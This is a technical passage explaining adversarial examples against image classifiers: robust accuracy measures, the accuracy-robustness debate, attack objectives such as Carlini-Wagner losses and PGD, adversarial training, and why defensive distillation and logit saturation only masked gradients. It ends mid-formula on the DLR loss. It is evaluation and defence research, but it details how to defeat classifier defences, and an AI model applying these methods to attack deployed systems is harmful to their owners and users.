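The distribution of minimum distances gives robust accuracy at every ε. If five inputs have minimum distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 0.15 and 40% at 0.3. The mean distance, 0.3, equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy plotted against ε.

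Two classifiers with the same mean minimum distance can have different robust accuracy at a given ε. Suppose every input has a minimum distance of 0.3 for one classifier, while for another, half the inputs have a minimum distance of 0 and half have 0.6. Both means are 0.3. At ε = 0.25 the first classifier's robust accuracy is 100% and the second's is 50%, but at ε = 0.5 the first has 0% and the second still has 50%. A defender who knows the attacker's limit should compare classifiers by their robust accuracy at that limit.

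Published robustness figures may not be comparable even when they use the same ε. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers, but not all, count an attack only if the classifier labeled the original input correctly. If a classifier has 90% ordinary accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, attacks succeed on 50% of the inputs it originally labeled correctly, but it fails under attack on 55% of all inputs.

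All these measures depend only on the worst change. An input with one bad neighbour counts the same as an input whose neighbours are almost all bad. Wang and colleagues point out that this can mislead when the changes are random rather than chosen by an attacker. Suppose noise cannot make a medical classifier err on 80% of scans but often does on the other 20%. That classifier may be worse for patients than one that withstands 95% of random noise overall.

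### Robustness at one input and at all of them

Robustness at a single input is called local robustness. A classifier that uses more than one label cannot be locally robust at every point of a connected input space (one without gaps). In such a space, two inputs with different labels can be joined by a series of steps no longer than ε. If the classifier were robust at every point along the way, no step would change the label, so the two inputs would have the same label, which is a contradiction.

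If each pixel has 256 brightness levels and the limit on changes is 8/255, an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 levels at a time. The attacker can then turn any image into any other image of the same size in at most 32 steps. If a classifier labels the first image a cat and the last a car, at least one of those steps must change the label.

Definitions of global robustness therefore use a weaker condition. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the classifier abstain near its decision boundaries and require only that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different labels. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires stability only where the classifier's confidence meets a threshold. Some researchers instead summarise local results over many test inputs, for example as robust accuracy. According to *A Survey of Neural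 Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), the field still lacks a precise definition that takes account of how the existing ones are related.

A classifier can still be robust at all real inputs if its boundaries lie away from them. Leino and colleagues proved that two inputs with different labels can both be robust at ε only if they are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels.

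### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, which is 1 − RA(ε), into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

Ordinary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. An attack can succeed only on inputs in these two groups. To lower robust error, a trainer may have to accept more ordinary error to reduce boundary error.

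Their example is the interval from 0 to 1, divided into segments of length ε that alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier has no ordinary error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has an ordinary error of 50% and no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%.

This example depends on the corrupted-instance definition. Each move that changes the perfect classifier's output takes the input into a stripe of the other class, where the new output is correct. Under the error-region definition, the perfect classifier has a robust error of 0%, and the constant classifier has a robust error of 100% because every input is within ε of one it misclassifies. A better definition or a smaller ε would remove the conflict.

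*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a more serious argument, using a model in which the true class y is +1 or −1. The first feature of each input equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each equal to ηy plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class 51% of the time. The average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

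An attacker who can change each feature by 2η = 0.06 moves the mean of that average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then has the correct sign only 0.1% of the time. The first feature is ±1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can do much better on both ordinary and robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier has 99% ordinary accuracy. The first feature is misleading on 5% of inputs, and the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of these. It must therefore follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when they disagree with the first. The attack creates this disagreement on the 95% of inputs where the first feature is right, so the classifier is now right on at most 20% of them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. In general, if the first feature is right with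 probability p, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the data distribution.

The theorem requires the robust feature to be imperfect, since with p = 1 it would be enough on its own. The weak features must together be more accurate than the robust one, and the attacker must be able to reverse them. If the attacker's limit were 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time. The true class must also stay y after the attack, even though the weak features now look exactly like those of the other class. This last premise is reasonable for photographs if people still see a cat when the network's weak features indicate a dog.

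Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image datasets don't resemble this model. They measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, while the usual attack limits are 0.1 and 0.031. They found similar results on two other datasets after excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images.

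If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class withstands any change smaller than r. An input that moves by m, with m less than r, is at most m from its own class and at least 2r − m from any other, which is more than m. For CIFAR-10, this would allow changes of up to about 0.1, three times the usual limit. For MNIST, it would allow changes of up to about 0.37, less than the 0.4 that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

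This refutes the claim that these benchmarks force a choice between accuracy and robustness, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the full distribution. Constructing their classifier also requires knowing the full extent of each class, which learning is supposed to discover. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that networks may rely on weak features even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, in which case training them to be robust would still reduce their accuracy.

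Yang and colleagues' own experiments show such a reduction. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network labelled 93.8% of test images correctly, but none under attack. A network that they trained on attacked images scored 83.5% without an attack and 43.5% with one. On its training images, the same network scored 99.8% without an attack and about 93% with one, so it was both accurate and robust on those images but much less so on new ones. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the accuracy under attack of their best CIFAR-10 network from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its ordinary accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation, and stresses the amount of training data.

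More data seems to help. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached a robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10. But they predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 networks on seven image collections and found that training on attacked images still reduces ordinary accuracy while increasing robustness.

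The results on changed labels also limit what Yang and colleagues' reply can establish. The images in CIFAR-10 are at least 0.212 from any image of another class, yet changes of 0.031 altered what people saw in about a tenth of the attacked images. CIFAR-10 doesn't contain the ambiguous images that lie between its classes. A nearest-class classifier would keep the original label on every attacked image and so have perfect robust accuracy, but under the error-region definition it would be wrong wherever people were right to change their minds.

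## The attacker's objective, from a changed label to a loss on logits

A classifier's minimum distance and robust accuracy both depend on the best possible attack. As Carlini and colleagues point out, computing that attack exactly is usually intractable, so researchers run a search and report the best input it finds. A poor search makes the classifier look more robust than it is. The result depends heavily on which quantity the search maximizes or minimizes, and the label is useless as that quantity.

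### Two goals and two problems

Let x be an input with true class y, and let v be the attacker's change. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x + v) ≠ y. A targeted attack on a wrong class t succeeds if C(x + v) = t. Leaving ties aside, an untargeted attacker needs a negative margin for y, M(x + v, y) < 0, while a targeted attacker needs a positive margin for t, M(x + v, t) > 0, which means the logit of t exceeds all the others.

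A targeted attack can be much harder than an untargeted one. In the running example, the logits are 4x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂ and 0, and the point (1, 1) belongs to class 1. An L∞ change of just over 0.5 can give it label 2. Giving it label 3 requires a change of just over 1, because the logits of classes 1 and 2 must both fall below 0.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, so the smallest change it needs is the smallest targeted change across all wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner describe it as a faster but often less accurate alternative to attacking every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original. Their experiments target the easiest wrong class for each image, the hardest, and one chosen at random.

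The attacker can turn either goal into one of two optimisation problems. The least-distance problem asks for the smallest change that succeeds. For a targeted attack, it is

minimise ‖v‖ subject to C(x + v) = t,

where x + v must also be a valid input, for example an image with every pixel between 0 and 1. The fixed-budget problem allows any change up to ε and asks for the most damaging one. For an untargeted attack, it is

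maximise L(x + v, y) subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε,

where L is a loss that should be high when the classifier is wrong. Least-distance attacks estimate the minimum distance, and fixed-budget attacks estimate robust accuracy at ε. An imperfect search can err in only one direction. It may find a distance that is too large or leave robust accuracy too high, but any adversarial example it does find is real.

### Why the label gives no direction

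Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient, but the predicted label doesn't provide a useful one. A loss that is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one is constant on either side of the decision boundary, so its gradient there is zero. At the boundary the loss jumps, so it has no gradient.

An attacker can use the logits to find which way to change the input. The margin of class 1 over class 2 is 3x₁ − x₂, so its gradient is (3, −1) everywhere, and the attacker can shrink the margin by lowering x₁ and raising x₂. Attackers therefore use a surrogate loss computed from the logits or probabilities.

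Szegedy and colleagues had minimised a weighted sum of the squared L2 distance and the target's cross-entropy, −log F_t. Carlini and Wagner asked whether another function would work better. They looked for a function f with f(x + v) ≤ 0 exactly when C(x + v) = t, and then minimised

‖v‖ + c · f(x + v)

for some positive constant c. If c is too small, staying at the original image is the best solution. If c is too large, the search reaches the target class but makes needlessly large changes. With the function they eventually chose, values below 0.1 rarely worked, and values above 1 always worked but gave worse examples. They used the smallest c that succeeded.

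### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f. In the table, max F and max Z are the largest probability and the largest logit among classes other than t. The notation (e)⁺ means e if e is positive and 0 otherwise, and softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is a smooth version of (e)⁺. The third column gives the value of each formula, as printed, at (1, 1) in the running example with class 2 as the target. The attack has not yet succeeded at this point, so f should be positive. The last two columns give the results for random targets.

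| Objective | Printed formula | Value at (1, 1) | Success | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 + log F_t | −1.13 | 100% | 4.35 |
| f2 | (max F − F_t)⁺ | 0.76 | 44% | 3.22 |
| f3 | softplus(max F − F_t) − log 2 | 0.45 | 44% | 3.47 |
| f4 | (0.5 − F_t)⁺ | 0.38 | 55% | 4.03 |
| f5 | −log(2F_t − 2) | undefined | 100% | 3.58 |
| f6 | (max Z − Z_t)⁺ | 2 | 100% | 3.47 |
| f7 | softplus(max Z − Z_t) − log 2 | 1.43 | 100% | 3.53 |

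The results come from 1,000 random instances of MNIST. For each instance, a binary search tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 steps of a standard optimiser at each value. The researchers also compared three ways of keeping pixels between 0 and 1: clipping the image after every step, clipping it inside the objective, and optimising w after writing each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies in that range. The table shows the results for the tanh method.

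The mean distance covers successful attacks only. The 3.22 for f2 is therefore an average over the 44% of cases where it worked, which may have been the easier ones, and is not an improvement on the 3.47 for f6. Against the hardest target for each image, f2 succeeded 18% of the time, while f6 still succeeded every time, at a mean distance of 6.03. Clipping after each step raised the success rate of f2 on random targets to 74%, but also raised its mean distance to 15.06. For f6, the three methods gave mean distances between 3.41 and 4.11. The objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

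Two of the printed formulas do not meet the paper's condition. The formula for f1 is at most 0 when F_t is at most 1/e (about 0.37), so it indicates success when the target is improbable. This is why its value at (1, 1) is negative. The formula for f5 is undefined because it takes the logarithm of 2F_t − 2, which is never positive when F_t is at most 1. The formula for f4 has a milder problem. It reaches 0 only when the target's probability is at least one half, although a class can be the top prediction with less. *Initial Query* (Carlini, 2024) later reprinted the seven formulas as a test in which language models had to list the wrong ones.

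Correcting f1 and f5 in the obvious way turns both into −log F_t minus a constant. Subtracting a constant does not affect the search, so the two should have produced nearly the same results, but their mean distances were 4.35 and 3.58. It is therefore unclear what the experiment computed for f1 and f5. The comparison of f2 with f6 is more reliable because both formulas are correct, apart from ties, and differ only in whether they use probabilities or logits.

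### Why raw probabilities worked badly

To explain the difference, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each original image to its adversarial example. The target class's logit changed almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. Its probability therefore followed a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at first and steep near the boundary.

With two classes, the target's probability barely changes while the true class has a large lead. If the true class leads by g in logits, the target's probability F_t is 1/(1 + e^g), and it grows at a rate of F_t(1 − F_t) as the lead shrinks. This rate is about 0.0000008 at a lead of 14, 0.0009 at a lead of 7, and 0.25 at a tie.

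No single value of c works well across such a range of slopes. At the original image, c has to be enormous, or the first step adds more to the distance than it takes off c·f. Near the boundary the slope is far greater, and with the same c, distance has almost no effect on the search. Carlini and Wagner report an average c of about a million for f4. With logits, the slope stays roughly constant along the path, so one moderate c works throughout.

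Carlini and Wagner also apply this explanation to f1, but it doesn't fit, because f1 is cross-entropy on the target class. The slope of −log F_t with respect to Z_t is F_t − 1, which is close to −1 when the target is improbable, because the logarithm undoes the softmax's exponential. This agrees with the table, where f1 and f5 use the logarithm of a probability and always succeeded, while f2, f3 and f4 use the probability itself and failed about half the time. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives, but in their results it was the worst only among the four that always succeeded.

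An untargeted attacker who tries to increase −log F_y has little gradient to follow when the classifier is very confident in the true class, because the slope with respect to Z_y is F_y − 1, which approaches zero as F_y approaches 1. Some defences have appeared to succeed because of this effect.

For their final L2 attack, Carlini and Wagner chose f6 and replaced its lower limit of 0 with −κ. With κ = 0, this loss stops falling once the input reaches the decision boundary. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ, which makes the target at least e^κ times as probable as any other class.

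### When the highest cross-entropy belongs to a failed attack

A surrogate loss can have a useful gradient and still lead the attacker to the wrong input. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that, for ten classes, compares two changes to an input. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The true class still has the highest probability, so the attack fails. The second gives the true class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the attack succeeds. The cross-entropy is −log 0.11 ≈ 2.21 for the failed attack and −log 0.49 ≈ 0.71 for the successful one, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the failed attack.

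The range of cross-entropy values that correct and wrong predictions can share grows with the number of classes. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) show in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that with K classes, a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of almost log K, and a wrong one as low as log 2. The shared range is 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 for a thousand. With two classes there is no overlap, because the prediction is wrong exactly when the true class's probability falls below one half.

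Robey and colleagues also construct a small classifier on which this happens. Its logits are

Z₁ = −x₂, Z₂ = −x₁, Z₃ = x₁.

The input is (0, −1), its true class is 1, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.8 in L2 distance. Moving it straight up to (0, −0.2) maximises cross-entropy at 0.97, but the logits there are (0.2, 0, 0), so the predicted label is still 1. Moving it the same distance diagonally, to about (0.57, −0.43), gives logits of (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and changes the label to 3, even though the cross-entropy is only 0.92.

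Cross-entropy depends on the combined probability of all the wrong classes. Moving straight up makes classes 2 and 3 gain equally on class 1, which reduces the probability of class 1 the most, but neither class overtakes it. Moving diagonally gives up the gain in class 2 so that class 3 overtakes class 1 and becomes the predicted class.

The margin fixes this because its sign is the attacker's goal. Robey and colleagues prove that the attacker can solve

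maximise Z_j(x + v) − Z_y(x + v) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε and all classes j ≠ y.

If the maximum margin within ε is positive, the change that achieves it is an adversarial example. If it is negative, no adversarial example exists within ε. The attacker can maximize the margin for each wrong class as a separate smooth problem and keep the best result, as the BETA attack does. The proof applies only to the true maximum. On a neural network, a gradient search may stop at a lower peak, so a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

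### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for the fixed-budget problem grew out of the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. Near x, a small change v raises the loss by approximately the sum of each v_i times the gradient in coordinate i. If no coordinate may change by more than ε, the largest such sum comes from moving every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

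x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

In the running example, if the loss is the negative of the margin, its gradient at (1, 1) is (−3, 1). The signs are (−1, +1), so a step of 0.5 in each coordinate leads to (0.5, 1.5), where the logits are (3.5, 3.5, 0) and classes 1 and 2 tie. Cross-entropy gives the same step because its gradient at (1, 1), about (−0.38, 0.11), has the same signs.

The step lowers the margin by 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 2, from 2 to 0. In general, the predicted margin after a sign step of size ε is M − ε‖∇M‖₁, where ‖∇M‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Jung and Szyller rank training examples by this estimate. The estimate is exact here because the logits are linear, so the minimum L∞ distance is 2/4 = 0.5.

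On a real network the gradient changes from place to place, and one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it:

x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now, y))),

where α is the step size and Π finds the nearest allowed input. For an L∞ limit, Π simply clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the example moves from (1, 1) to (0.8, 1.2), (0.6, 1.4) and (0.4, 1.6), and the margin falls from 2 to 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4. A fourth step would reach (0.2, 1.8), which is too far from the start, so the projection returns it to (0.4, 1.6).

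Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual test. They started it from random points in the perturbation set, since different starts can lead to different peaks in the loss. They ran PGD 100,000 times on each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that they plotted. The runs ended at many distinct peaks with very similar losses and no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, but acknowledged that isolated ones could exist.

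Restarts and extra steps still made a difference. On their robust MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. Their evidence about peaks also concerns only cross-entropy, and the counterexample from Robey and colleagues shows that an input at the highest peak of that loss can still be classified correctly.

### Does the choice of loss matter in practice?

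In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, PGD was slightly stronger with cross-entropy than with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. Their robust CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps on cross-entropy and 46.8% against 30 steps on the margin loss. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% with cross-entropy and 94.0% with the margin loss, after 40 steps each.

Later comparisons mostly favour the margin loss. Le and colleagues attacked one network on each of three image collections. Their cross-entropy attack was Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it typically halves the step when fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, and it can return to the best point found so far. AutoAttack combines versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks and is the usual standard for published comparisons.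 The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Collection | Classes | No attack | Cross-entropy | Minimum-margin attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 84.59% | 58.39% | 56.01% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 65.45% | 33.55% | 27.90% | 27.68% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 52.92% | 29.36% | 25.66% | 25.26% |

Testing the CIFAR-100 network with cross-entropy alone would overstate its robust accuracy by almost six percentage points. The gap is larger with 100 or 1,000 classes than with 10, as we would expect from the overlap argument, although three networks are too few to establish a trend. The minimum-margin attack came within half a point of AutoAttack on all three networks, and on CIFAR-10 it took 2 minutes, compared with 104 for AutoAttack.

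Robey and colleagues found similar results with BETA. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available, its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times as fast on average. But BETA has to attack every wrong class, so it needs more computation as the number of classes grows.

The loss also matters to attackers who cannot compute gradients. *Square Attack* is a random search that needs only the classifier's scores. In *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), Square Attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin, on the same network with the same budget. The paper's explanation is that the margin always measures progress against the currently strongest wrong class, whereas cross-entropy spreads the effort over all wrong classes. Choosing one wrong class early and attacking only that one raised the success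 rate with cross-entropy to 98.0%. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives a similar reason for using Carlini and Wagner's loss inside PGD.

### The defender's problem

A defender can use the same search during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's aim as

minimise over θ: E[max L(θ, x + v, y)], with the maximum over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack, and the whole expression is the adversarial risk with a surrogate loss. Adversarial training alternates between the two parts. For each batch of training examples, the program attacks the current network with PGD, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked inputs.

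Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, supports this procedure. If v is the worst change for the current weights, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at x + v also reduces the worst-case loss, provided the step is small enough. The theorem assumes a smooth network and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds in practice, but Mądry and colleagues showed experimentally that the method still works.

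The strength of the inner attack was crucial. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training inputs | No attack | One sign step | 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Images attacked with one sign step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Images attacked with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

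Training against a single-step attack produced a network that classified images altered by that attack more accurately than ordinary images, but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, since the smallest networks ended up giving every image the same label when trained against PGD.

Adversarial training remains the main practical defence. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls it the "dominant defense framework", and *Robust Alignment* (2026) says it is widely recognised as the most effective practical method. Its usual form uses cross-entropy for both the attack and the defence.

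Robey and colleagues argue that this removes any guarantee of robustness. Their criticism is convincing for the attacker, because a high cross-entropy doesn't prove that an attack exists, but it is too strong for the defender, because a low enough worst-case cross-entropy does guarantee robustness. If the cross-entropy is below log 2 throughout the perturbation set, the true class has a probability above one half everywhere in the set, so no attack can succeed. The guarantee disappears in practice because PGD finds only a lower bound on the worst case.

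Their remedy is to give the two sides different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class wins, and the defender minimises cross-entropy at the input the attacker finds. The main benefit was less robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy on test images that often follows a peak during ordinary adversarial training. In their experiment, robust accuracy fell from 46.7% at its best to 39.9% at the end for a network trained with ten steps of PGD, but only from 45.7% to 45.4% for one trained with ten steps of BETA. A trainer can also avoid the decline by keeping the best version of the network. The best versions of these two were almost equal against Auto-PGD, at 44.4% and 44.3%, and training with BETA took considerably more computation.

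The usual surrogates have partial theoretical support. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) proves that if two classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier whose worst-case surrogate loss is close to the minimum also has a robust error close to the minimum. The bound weakens as the best attacks make the true class more ambiguous, and for some losses it can fail completely if the most robust classifier is not essentially unique.

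Real networks are often far from the minimum of the surrogate loss, where a lower loss need not mean a lower error. Le and colleagues prove that the average worst-case loss ranks all classifiers in the same order as robust error only if the loss is essentially the yes-or-no error itself. Even the average margin can rank classifiers differently from robust error. Suppose one classifier has a worst-case margin of 0.1 on every input, and another has a margin of 100 on 1% of inputs and −0.5 on the rest. The second has the higher average margin, about 0.5, but an attacker can fool it on 99% of inputs. The margin is the right quantity for attacking a single input, but its average is a poor way to compare classifiers. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy under attack had the higher classification error.

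Other alternatives keep the min-max structure and change one part of it. TRADES, the training method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues based on their division of robust error, adds a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images. A trainer can adjust the penalty's weight to trade ordinary accuracy for robustness. MART, a later variant, gives different treatment to examples that the network already misclassifies.

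*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) changes the attack instead. It starts from a weighted sum of distance and loss, much like the one Carlini and Wagner minimised, but samples adversarial examples from a distribution by taking noisy gradient steps. The network then trains on a varied sample of attacks rather than the single worst one PGD could find.

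## Defences that distort or hide the scores

Minimum distance and robust accuracy depend only on which label the classifier assigns to each input. Rescaling, rounding or hiding the scores without changing any labels therefore removes no adversarial examples. But most attacks use the scores to decide where to search, so these defences can make those attacks fail, and the classifier then looks more robust than it is.

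### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress a network. A large "teacher" network labels the training examples with its class probabilities, such as 80% for a seven and 20% for a one, and a smaller network learns to reproduce these soft labels. In 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues turned the method into a defence by making the two networks the same size and raising the temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax. Their procedure has four steps:

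1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training example at temperature T and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Classify new inputs with the second network at temperature 1.

Soft labels were meant to keep the second network from fitting its training data too closely, which might remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. The first tests were very encouraging. They used an attack that changes a few pixels at a time and stops after changing 112. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

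Carlini and Wagner traced this fall to the size of the logits. During training, the softmax receives the logits divided by T, so the network has to make them about T times larger than usual to bring the true class's probability near 1. Step 4 removes the division, but the logits stay large. The sum of their absolute values (their L1 norm) averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. With logits this large, the probabilities of the wrong classes are usually so small that they round to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. In this state, called softmax saturation, the gradient of the cross-entropy also rounds to 0, so an attack that follows it makes no progress.

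Step 4 cannot make the network more robust, because changing the temperature leaves every label the same. The first three steps could, because they produce a new network whose decision boundaries may be farther from the data. An attacker has to undo the effect of the temperature to find out whether they are.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before computing the gradient, and made two smaller changes to the pixel attack. The modified attack produced its chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing an average of 36.4 pixels. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary network because the attack was adapted to distilled ones, but it gives no evidence that distillation helped.

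In their longer paper, they attacked distilled networks using the logit objective that had performed best of the seven they compared. The attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, whether they measured changes in L0, L2 or L∞. For random targets, the average L2 distance was 2.2 on MNIST, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary network, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.33. The CIFAR-10 distance is nearly double that of the ordinary network, but it is still less than the L2 distance produced by turning one black pixel white. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example, so raising the temperature had stopped the old attack without moving the decision boundaries farther from the images.

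The original pixel attack also used logits, but it failed on distilled networks because it gives every logit equal weight. It selects pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of all the others. If the least likely class's logit goes from −100 to −90, its probability is still practically zero, but the change counts heavily against the pixels that caused it. Distillation enlarges these irrelevant differences along with the relevant ones. The margin avoids the problem because it compares only the leading classes. Carlini and Wagner also found that the single-step fast gradient sign attack still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits by T, which they could not explain.

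They also broke the defence with a transfer attack, which doesn't need the defended network's gradients because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network, requiring the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least κ, and gave these images to a distilled network. With κ = 40, almost all of them fooled it. For transfer between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough.

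### Saturation in the running example

The running example shows how saturation can stop an attack. Its logits are 4x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂ and 0, and the point (1, 1) belongs to class 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

∇(−log F_y) = (F_y − 1)∇Z_y + the sum of F_i∇Z_i over the other classes i.

At (1, 1), the class probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and the gradients of the logits are (4, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0). If the first class is the correct one, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is about (−0.38, 0.11), so an attacker should lower x₁ and raise x₂.

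Multiplying every logit by 10 lowers the probability of class 2 to 2×10⁻⁹ and changes the exact gradient to about (−6×10⁻⁸, 2×10⁻⁸). The gradient is millions of times smaller, but its signs are the same. PGD in L∞ uses only the signs, so with exact arithmetic it would take the same steps as before.

A computer rounds the probabilities. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6×10⁻⁸ apart, so the probability of class 1 rounds to exactly 1. The first term of the formula becomes zero, leaving only the term for class 2, which is 2×10⁻⁹ times (10, 20). Both entries are positive, so the attack raises x₁ when it should lower it. If the factor is 100 instead of 10, the probability of class 2 is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero, and the attack doesn't change the input.

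The table shows three PGD steps of 0.2 with a limit of 0.6.

| Logits multiplied by | Exact gradient at (1, 1) | Gradient in 32-bit arithmetic | End point | Label there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.38, 0.11) | (−0.38, 0.11) | (0.4, 1.6) | 2 |
| 10 | (−6×10⁻⁸, 2×10⁻⁸) | (2×10⁻⁸, 4×10⁻⁸) | (1.6, 1.6) | 1 |
| 100 | (−4×10⁻⁸⁵, 1×10⁻⁸⁵) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The three classifiers agree on the label of every input, and the minimum distance at (1, 1) is 0.5 for each. An evaluator who ran only this attack would call the second and third robust at 0.6. Dividing the logits by the same factor, or attacking the margin instead, gives the right answer every time.

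Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 network. Its gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and PGD on the cross-entropy had almost no effect until they divided the logits by a constant. Without the division, an improved version of that attack reduced the accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. The network's makers had reported 43.17%, only about three percentage points higher.

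Saturation also hides differences between adversarial examples. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, altered a photograph of an arctic fox until a network labelled it a radio with confidence 1, and then continued the attack. The leading logit kept rising while the confidence stayed at 1. They proposed raising an alarm when the leading logit is far above its usual range for genuine images. The alarm catches attackers who continue long after they have succeeded, but an attacker who knows about it can stop soon after crossing the decision boundary. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defender has to assume that the attacker knows the defence, although Ozbulak and his co-authors consider this assumption unfair.

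### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The label does not depend on the scale of the logits, but the cross-entropy and the size of the margin do. An extreme scale could therefore still cause numerical trouble for an attack on the margin. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −(Z_y − max Z_k) / (Z_first − Z_third),

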